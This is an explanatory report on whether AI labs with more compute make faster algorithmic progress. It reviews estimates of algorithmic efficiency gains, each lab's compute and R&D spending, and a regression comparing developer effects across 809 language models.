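# Do AI labs with more compute make faster algorithmic progress? The evidence from comparing labs

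## What is being compared: compute, efficiency and research speed

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firm DeepSeek train large neural networks, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Researchers call this computing power compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A lab can improve its models by using more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the compute it has. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 2014 and 2023 the compute used to train language models grew about a million-fold, and that better training methods improved performance as much as a further 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. They add that the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation and that their data contain no gain that large.

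Some AI labs have at least ten times as much compute as others, and researchers disagree about whether the labs with more compute find better methods faster. Claims that a country's or company's lead in compute will become a lead in research depend on the answer. If research speed rises steeply with compute, the lead compounds each year. If it rises slowly, or if methods leak quickly, a rival with a tenth of the chips can stay within months of the leading lab.

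### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress means a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early measurement from OpenAI, counted the FLOP that later methods needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does the same for language models. The training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

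Suppose the usual recipe needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score on a test, and a new recipe needs only 2 × 10²⁴. The new recipe has a compute factor of 5. A lab could use it to reach the same score with less compute, but more often it uses the full 10²⁵ FLOP and gets a model that the old recipe could have matched only with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's effective compute is therefore 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method.

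The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because cleaner or better-chosen training data also lowers the compute a model needs. *AI software progress*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues could not separate data quality from better use of the same data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), that data accounts for most of the gains. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the later model's recipe would be about a million times more efficient, but the two architectures do not look that different. The training text, however, changed from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic material, and labs now pay suppliers billions of dollars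 for data. Some of what looks like better research at a rich lab may therefore come from a bigger data budget.

### Level and rate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto one scale of capability and then related capability to training compute with a short formula:

C = k · log F + b

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute, k sets how much capability increases with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The formula separates three ways a lab can lead. A lab can have the most capable model (the highest C) because it used the most training compute, even with ordinary methods. It can have the best compute efficiency (the highest b), meaning it gets the most capability from a given amount of training compute at a given time, and still have a weaker model because its F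 is small. Or its b can be rising fastest, even if it started low.

To tell whether labs with more compute make faster algorithmic progress, we need to know how fast b rises at each lab. Test scores alone give only C. Combining them with an estimate of training compute gives b for one model on one date. Measuring how fast b rises takes several models from the same lab, the training compute of each, and some idea of how much of the improvement the lab found for itself.

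Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives an example of how easily a lab's efficiency can be confused with its rate of improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute estimates are right, the more sensible reading is that OpenAI had the better training recipe that summer. Treating the two models as points on one trend would instead imply that efficiency improves fivefold a month, or about 240 million times a year. The comparison doesn't show which lab was improving faster, and xAI could have been closing the gap at the time.

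Capability scores are even weaker evidence because the top models score so close together. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the same framework. For scale, Cunningham and colleagues put the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 16 points. A two-point gap could mean that two labs have equal methods and equal compute, or just as easily that a large difference in one offsets a large difference in the other.

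### Larger runs and more experiments

Labs can use compute to improve capability in two ways. They can use more in the final training run, which produces the weights of a released model, and this raises F directly. They can also use more for research, both for experiments (training many smaller models to see whether an idea works) and for running AI systems that help with the work. This should raise b sooner. By most accounts, frontier labs use more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

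Economists who study the research route mostly borrow a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, with A for algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability) and R for research effort,

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people and experiments working in parallel duplicate each other's work; *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the stepping-on-toes parameter. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Papers differ in what they include in R. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes only experimental compute, partly because this is plausible and partly because it keeps the model simple. Others combine compute with researchers.

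The key quantity for comparing labs is the elasticity of research speed to compute, which is the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic progress for a one per cent change in research compute, with the researchers and everything else held fixed. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling compute doubles research speed, and an elasticity of 0 means that extra compute has no effect on it. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* assumes a starting value of 0.5 rather than measuring it.

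The two routes can also conflict. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the possibility that research depends on the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best model. That number is roughly the lab's research compute divided by the compute of one frontier training run. A lab with ten times the research compute of a rival can run no more of these experiments if its frontier training run also uses ten times the compute. If so, a compute lead speeds up research only to the extent that the lab doesn't use it to train larger models.

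### Two labs, ten times apart

Suppose two labs start with the same methods and equally good researchers, but Lab A has ten times as much research compute as Lab B. If Lab A improves its efficiency tenfold a year and the elasticity is 0.5, its research is 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast as Lab B's. Lab B then needs about 3.2 years to make the tenfold gain that Lab A makes in one, and its efficiency improves about 2.1-fold in a single year. After two years, Lab A has improved its efficiency 100-fold and Lab B about 4.3-fold, so Lab A is about 23 times as efficient. If Lab B also trains its models on a tenth of the compute, Lab A has about 230 times as much effective compute.

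On the scale of the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, where k is about 0.168 and the best models gain 0.55 units a year, a 23-fold difference in efficiency equals roughly 0.53 units, or a year of progress at the frontier. The 23-fold figure depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. The two-year gap is about 7-fold at an elasticity of 0.25 and 63-fold at 1.

This assumes that no discoveries leak between the labs. If instead everything the richer lab discovers reaches the poorer one six months later, the poorer lab stays 3.2-fold behind in efficiency. With a three-month lag, it stays 1.8-fold behind. In either case, the poorer lab's models improve tenfold every year, the same as the richer lab's, although its own research runs at a third of the speed. Real labs fall somewhere between these two cases of no leakage and full leakage, so the rate at which a lab's models improve is a poor guide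 to how fast the lab makes discoveries.

The example holds both labs' speeds constant, but in Jones's model the leading lab works on harder problems while the lab behind still has easier ones left. Suppose the richer lab's compute grows fast enough to sustain its tenfold pace, and the other lab always has a tenth as much compute. With β at 0.5, the gap between them reaches about 7-fold after two years and stops widening at tenfold. With β at 1, it stops widening at about 3.2-fold. In the long run both labs improve at the same pace, and the compute advantage produces a lasting difference in level. A study that found equal rates of progress at rich and poor labs would therefore not show that compute is useless for research.

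### How fast the field as a whole moves

The tenfold yearly gain in the example is one of several published guesses. In 2024, Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to results from over 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. Their figure covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which later teaches it to follow instructions and to reason. It is now best treated as historical, and newer estimates are mostly higher. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures how fast the compute needed to match an already-reached level of performance falls.

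| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× on updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best methods for their date | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with a level already reached | 60× | depends on subjective weights |
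| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), 2026 | All training, personal best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and can see its internal numbers, guessed about 4× a year in 2025. A central range of 3 to 10 times a year is fair, though it is not a confidence interval. The choice within this range matters because if the richer lab in the example gains threefold a year instead of tenfold, the gap after two years is 4.5-fold instead of 23-fold.

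Much of the spread comes from a single parameter, k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. Ho and colleagues (2025) find that b rises by 0.297 units a year at the frontier. They convert this into a compute gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year, where 0.168 is their estimate of k. That estimate rests on only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Using Llama 2 alone gives a yearly gain of 4×. Using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, because its k is smaller, meaning that extra compute adds less capability and better methods have to account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no firm reason to drop it.

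The data are also poor. Labs seldom disclose training compute, particularly for recent models, and tests saturate within a year or two. Post-training compute is mostly unknown, so the figures include only part of the gains from teaching models to reason. There may also be no single yearly rate of algorithmic progress, because some innovations help more at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues interpret *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) as implying a rate of 1.5× a year for small training runs and 2.5× for frontier ones.

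In the Epoch AI essay, Ho concedes the weakness in his earlier work that matters most for comparing labs. His model let the quality of methods depend only on the date, so it assumed that all labs were equally good at any given time. He calls that "clearly false". Parker Whitfill, an economist who has worked on the same problem, argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. For example, if strong labs contribute more of the later models in a dataset, the change in which labs are measured will look like algorithmic progress. The commonly quoted yearly rates therefore average over the differences between labs that are in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside individual labs among the biggest unknowns that AI companies could settle by publishing their own data.

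## How much research compute each lab has

To test whether labs with more compute find better methods faster, we need to know each lab's research compute, which labs rarely publish. Cunningham and colleagues also list as unknown how labs divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running models. Outsiders usually start from a lab's total compute or total spending. They subtract the compute that serves customers to get R&D compute, then subtract the final training runs to get research compute. Each subtraction adds error to an already uncertain total.

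### Estimates from power and chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the widest count of compute in use, covering five US labs. It measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common data-centre processor) that would have the same peak speed as a lab's mix of chips.

OpenAI is the easiest lab to estimate because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into H100e by assuming which generations of Nvidia hardware OpenAI had at each date, which gives about 103,000 for 2023, 386,000 for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025. The H100e total grew 17-fold while power grew less than tenfold because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)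 also estimates the 2025 figure from OpenAI's cloud compute spending that year, which the press reported as $16 billion. Dividing that sum by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar result.

The other labs' compute is harder to estimate, except for xAI's. The figure for Anthropic's power capacity, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor. xAI, which SpaceX has since bought and which Epoch AI now lists as SpaceXAI, had most of its chips at two sites in Memphis that outsiders know well, so its total is the most certain of the five. For Google and Meta, it is hard to work out what share of the company's chips the AI lab gets. Google owned about five million H100e at the end of 2025 and says that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. But that split doesn't give Google DeepMind's share, because the cloud half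 includes serving Gemini models to companies and the other half includes work such as recommending videos. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind gets slightly under half of the total. For Meta, third-party estimates split the chips evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025, shortly before Meta shifted its priorities towards frontier AI.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals are wide. The top of the interval is about 1.3 times the bottom for SpaceXAI, 1.7 times for OpenAI, 2 times for Anthropic, 2.5 times for DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta. The central estimates for the labs with the most and least compute differ by a factor of only 2.8, so the uncertainty about DeepMind alone is nearly as large as the spread among all five labs. OpenAI probably had more compute than Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell whether it had more than DeepMind.

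This limits what a comparison of the big US labs can show. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a 2.8-fold advantage makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and a study would have to detect that difference using compute estimates that may be off by half. Random error in those estimates also tends to make compute look less important than it is. Some labs appear to have the most compute only because someone overestimated their chips, and they will not progress as fast as those estimates would predict. Finding the effect of compute therefore depends mostly on comparisons with labs that have much less of it, and almost all the evidence on those labs is in dollars.

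### Estimates from spending

Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their R&D compute spending. Anthropic's prospectus followed in September. These filings are the best spending records available because companies are accountable for their accuracy. Most other figures come from leaks to journalists.

Anthropic's filing is a rare chance to check the accuracy of the leaks. Epoch AI had estimated the company's total 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, using projections that The Information, a technology news site, obtained that December. Epoch AI expected the projections to be close to the final result because the year was nearly over. According to Longport, a financial news service, the same estimate put compute at $6.8 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that the prospectus lists $7.33 billion for compute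 and infrastructure and $12.65 billion for all operating expenses. The compute estimate was 7% too low and the total was 23% too low. The compute error is much smaller than the uncertainty in chip counts, but few leaks come so late in the year, so others may be less accurate.

Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, however, because labs pay very different prices. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports from an amended filing that Anthropic's compute costs were $18.8 billion for January to September 2026. The third quarter accounted for about $9.9 billion, including $5 billion for short-term capacity, which is much more expensive per unit than capacity under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. Anthropic's compute therefore grew by less than its bill did. A lab that signed long contracts early can get far more compute for the same money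 than one that buys at short notice.

The comparison between labs also depends on whether compute is measured by annual spending or year-end capacity. Anthropic had around 70% as much compute as OpenAI by power capacity at the end of 2025, but its compute spending over the year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if, as Epoch AI suggests, Anthropic's spending rose steeply towards the end of the year. The spending ratio is more useful for explaining research done during 2025, because chips that arrived in December couldn't have been used for experiments earlier in the year.

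### Experiments and final training runs

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. The figures came from documents that investors saw in September 2024 and that later reached journalists, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years", meaning that the accounts spread the cost over several years and the actual outlay was larger. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows where it draws the line between training and research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute.

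Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a cost of about $130 million and the high values about $1.2 billion, so the estimate is loose. Its central estimate for all the models together was around $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. The remaining $4.5 billion went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Nobody has published a further breakdown.

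The main finding holds under several changes to its inputs. Final runs' share of research spending rises to 12% if that spending was really $1 billion, and falls to 8% if the accounts spread it over three years. The share stays well under half even with GPT-4.5 at its highest cost.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, asked whether the same was true of MiniMax and Zhipu. The prospectuses give R&D compute spending directly. The cost of the final runs has to come from estimates of each model's training compute, which Denain and Wu convert to dollars as follows:

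cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume H800 chips, a utilisation of 15 to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then costs about $22 million at 25% and $2, and from $12 million to $56 million across the full ranges. For reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training, they give a utilisation of 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, which suggests that little is known about that stage.

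| | OpenAI | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Share for final training runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes research for Hailuo. Zhipu's share is probably a little too high because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute suppliers but not hardware that Zhipu owns or leases.

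Denain and Wu point out that a lab behind the frontier could learn from the leaders which ideas work, skip many experiments and put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Zhipu doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax all spent most of their R&D compute on something other than the models they released, although OpenAI's budget was 23 times Zhipu's and 35 times MiniMax's. Excluding final runs, OpenAI's research compute was about 24 times Zhipu's and 41 times MiniMax's.

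These are shares of spending, and shares of operations could differ. Chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail and researchers stop to debug, than during a final run that engineers have tuned to keep them busy. If OpenAI's final runs used chips twice as efficiently as its experiments, they would account for about 18% of operations, compared with 9.6% of spending. That is still a small share, but multiplying a lab's chip count by 90% isn't a reliable way to estimate the compute used for experiments.

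A lab's final training runs can shrink while its research compute grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while the company's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Databases of models mostly record final training runs, because labs sometimes disclose those. Anyone using these databases to rank labs by research compute would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back in 2025.

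### The labs side by side

The table gives the latest available figure for each lab. A dash means that the figure is missing.

| Lab | Total compute in use, December 2025 (90% interval) | Total compute spending | R&D compute spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m H100e (1.25–2.19m) | $16bn, 2025 | $9bn, 2025, projected | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | 1.19m H100e (0.84–1.72m) | $18.8bn, Jan–Sept 2026 | at least $5.9bn, Jan–June 2026 | Epoch AI; CNN Chile; Tom's Hardware |
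| Google (DeepMind) | 1.58m H100e (1.01–2.55m) | – | – | Epoch AI |
| Meta (Superintelligence Labs) | 1.00m H100e (0.61–1.64m) | – | – | Epoch AI |
| xAI | 0.62m H100e (0.55–0.70m) | – | – | Epoch AI |
| ByteDance | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | – |
| Zhipu | – | – | $216m, July 2024–June 2025 | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax | – | – | $141m, Oct 2024–Sept 2025 | Denain and Wu |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | – |

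The Anthropic research figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The Chinese labs have no chip counts because Epoch AI (2026) started with the US labs, which its researchers know better, though it also plans to cover labs that have fewer resources but compete on capability. This leaves ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the strongest Chinese developers, without a usable figure of any kind. Even figures for all of Alibaba's data centres would not show how much compute its Qwen team uses. No lab in the table has both a chip count and a dependable figure for research compute.

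Comparing labs within a column is risky because the estimates have different dates and compute grows so fast. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of the last two years. At that pace, estimates for dates a year apart differ fourfold even for a lab whose position relative to other labs hasn't changed, and a tenfold gap amounts to about 20 months of growth. Zhipu's figure covers a period ending in June 2025, and Anthropic's covers one ending in 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs for the first nine months of 2026 were 329% higher than a year earlier, so dividing Anthropic's latest figure by Zhipu's would greatly exaggerate the gap.

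Comparing spending over roughly the same period is more useful. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The filings roughly support this. The two Chinese firms together spent $357 million on R&D compute over twelve-month periods that fall mostly in 2025 or slightly before it, while Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models. That is about 11 times their combined spending, and closer to 20 or 30 times what either spent alone. A comparison between labs could plausibly detect differences this large, and they are much larger than the errors in the estimates.

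### Why total compute is a poor guide to research compute

The share of compute that goes to serving customers differs between labs and changes from year to year. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and roughly half in 2025, as its products grew. At Anthropic, by contrast, the share spent on serving paying customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and a generous allowance for free users, and found that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

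At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 46% more chips than Anthropic. If half of OpenAI's chips and two thirds of Anthropic's were used for R&D, OpenAI's lead in R&D chips would be only about 10%, well within the error on either lab's total. This is only an illustration, because it applies Anthropic's 2026 share to its 2025 chips, but it shows that two labs with quite different totals could have nearly the same research compute.

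Anthropic's $5.9 billion is also broader than research compute. It includes final training runs and all employee use of Claude. Some of that use is research compute, such as writing code for an experiment, but drafting sales emails is not. Anthropic says it manages compute as a single pool shared across all workloads and does not disclose how it divides the pool. Sharing the pool makes research compute hard to separate from other uses, even for Anthropic, and lets chips move from research to customers when demand is high.

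Counting chips by owner can also misstate how much compute a lab uses. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a ranking by ownership would place two of the labs with the most compute near the bottom. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own either, according to its prospectus, as reported in ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Renting also moves compute between labs in ways an annual estimate will miss. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, around 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Those chips were part of xAI's total in December 2025, and a count by owner would still assign them to xAI's parent company.

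Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, and OpenAI's reported capacity presumably excludes those chips. Epoch AI estimates that including them would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. Leaving them out is harmless, or even helpful, when studying research, because none of them run OpenAI's experiments. But Epoch AI's total for DeepMind includes the compute used to serve Gemini through Google's cloud, so comparing the two totals directly overstates DeepMind's research compute relative to OpenAI's.

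Announced contracts reflect compute in use even less closely. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments reached about $895 billion by the autumn of 2026, but only around $70 billion falls due within twelve months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that at the end of June the company had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for compute. Some of the chips belong to companies that investors set up only to borrow money, buy hardware and rent it to Anthropic, so those chips appear on neither Anthropic's books nor a cloud provider's.

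Converting different chips into one unit also hides differences that matter for training. The H800, which Nvidia built for China under US export controls, counts as a full H100e because H100e measures peak speed, and the two chips have the same peak. But the H800 moves data more slowly, so Denain and Wu assume that Chinese labs reach a lower fraction of peak speed. Comparing labs by power instead overstates the computing power of those with older chips, which draw more power per H100e. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.9 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.1 at the end of 2025.

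For Chinese labs, some hardware may be missing from the records. Estimates of who owns the world's chips divide vendors' revenue by average prices, then assign the chips to known buyers and put the rest in a category called "Other". If a Chinese lab rents chips in a foreign data centre, they are counted under the data centre's owner. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That is over eight times the combined yearly R&D compute spending of MiniMax and Zhipu, but the trade figures don't include which companies got the chips.

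## Statistical comparisons of models from different developers

Outsiders seldom know how much compute a lab has for research, but they can often estimate how much it used to train a particular model, and independent testers publish that model's scores. This allows a narrower comparison of which developers get the best results from the compute used to train their models. Researchers usually make this comparison with a regression, which fits one equation to many models and splits each score into parts associated with training compute, release date and developer.

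### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted such an equation to 809 language models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. By "secret sauce" they mean methods and data that one developer has and others lack. Their measure of capability is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with scores corrected for lucky guesses. They converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), because scores flatten out near 0% and 100% while log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The equation is

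log-odds = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

A tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. The period effect is the gain all developers made over time. Mertens and colleagues divide the two and a half years into three periods and compare the later two with the first. The developer effect is how much better a developer's models score than their compute and date would predict. Ten developers have their own effect, and the rest are grouped by size, with small developers as the baseline. Any remaining difference in score is specific to the individual model.

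Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). They collected the token counts by hand from release papers and model pages. For 16 models, including important closed ones from the big labs, they had to use third-party estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

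The dataset of 809 models is smaller than it sounds. Only 122 of them come from the ten named developers. On the leaderboard, 211 base models account for 770 entries, so several hundred entries are existing models trained a little further. Each of these is assigned its base model's compute. The "small developers" in the baseline therefore include many people who adapted a bigger company's model, so they aren't a good stand-in for small labs that train from scratch.

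### From a developer effect to a compute factor

A developer effect on the log-odds scale means little by itself. Mertens and colleagues convert it by working out how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. If a developer's effect is v, the compute factor M must satisfy 0.789 · log₁₀ M = v, so

M = 10^(v / 0.789)

The period effects convert the same way. The effect for the last period is 0.692, and dividing it by 0.789 gives 0.877, so the shared gain is 10^0.877, or 7.5-fold. A developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score that an average developer got in late 2024.

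The middle period's effect is 0.702, almost identical to the last period's. Taken literally, this means that developers as a group improved nearly eightfold by early 2024 and then not at all for about nine months. Most other estimates imply that methods improved at least twofold over nine months. The margins of error are probably wide enough to be consistent with a twofold gain. The leaderboard's dates may also matter, because they record when somebody uploaded a model, and people kept uploading new versions of old base models.

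The table gives the effect that Mertens and colleagues published for each developer. The compute factors are calculated with the formula. The last column uses their separate regression on the larger half of the named developers' models, in which the effect of a tenfold increase in compute is only 0.467. That column sets DeepSeek to 1.

| Developer | Developer effect (standard error) | Compute factor against small developers | Large models only, against DeepSeek |
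|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61× | – |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60.5× | 1.3× |
| 01.AI (a Chinese start-up) | 1.071 (0.159) | 23× | 0.6× |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13× | 7× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10× | 4× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9× | 2.4× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7× | 0.2× |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6× | 1.1× |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5× | 0.1× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3× | 1× |

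The estimates are least certain for the three closed labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which matter most to this question. They have few models in the data, and most of their compute figures are guesses. Even if the compute coefficient is exactly 0.789, the 95% confidence interval for OpenAI's factor runs from 0.2 to about 550.

The order also changes with the sample. Among large models, the labs with the most compute do well: xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have higher factors than DeepSeek, while Alibaba and Meta have much lower ones. Nvidia has no figure in that sample, which suggests that it is the baseline. If so, Nvidia has the highest factor overall but by far the lowest among large models. xAI's high rank is also odd, because Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size.

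Mertens and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores each part of the equation explains. Because compute, date and developer overlap, they used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages each factor's contribution. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation. Developer effects explain 14–18% according to the paper's introduction and 14–34% according to its results section, which covers more of the subsamples. Shared progress explains 3–10%.

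Between 32% and 47% of the variation is specific to individual models. After allowing for developer, period and compute, the model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as the model at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap is 186-fold. Specialisation, fine-tuning and errors in the compute figures all contribute to this spread. Since models from the same lab can differ by a factor of 40, a lab's average is a poor guide to how good its next model will be. Two labs' averages can also differ only because of which models they chose to release.

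### Compute at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute. They get this figure by comparing the top scorer of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B at 30.2%, with the top scorer of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects 0.3. The part of the score that these factors don't explain was 1.3 lower for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2. In their data, GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model that got the top score because of its compute.

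This depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 5,000 times Llama 2's. This figure is almost certainly too high. The top of the range behind Epoch AI's cost estimate is 100,000 H100s running for 165 days. Even at their peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they would have done only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At a more realistic 30% of peak, the total is about 4 × 10²⁶. With that figure, compute would add about 2.2 instead of 2.9, still over four fifths of the rise, and more than half of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear.

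The result is much less secure when a lab with little compute has the top model. As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures. DeepSeek-V3 then had the top score, 73.2%, and they still found that compute was the main driver. (The parts of the published breakdown for this version should sum to 1.8, the difference between the two scores, but they sum to 1.2.) They list DeepSeek-V3's training compute as about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10^25.8). Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at only 4 × 10²⁴.

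The likely cause is the formula. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 671 billion times 14.8 trillion gives the figure that Mertens and colleagues list, while using the 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. If 4 × 10²⁴ is right, compute explains only about 0.55 of the 1.8-point rise from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, and better methods and data would account for the rest.

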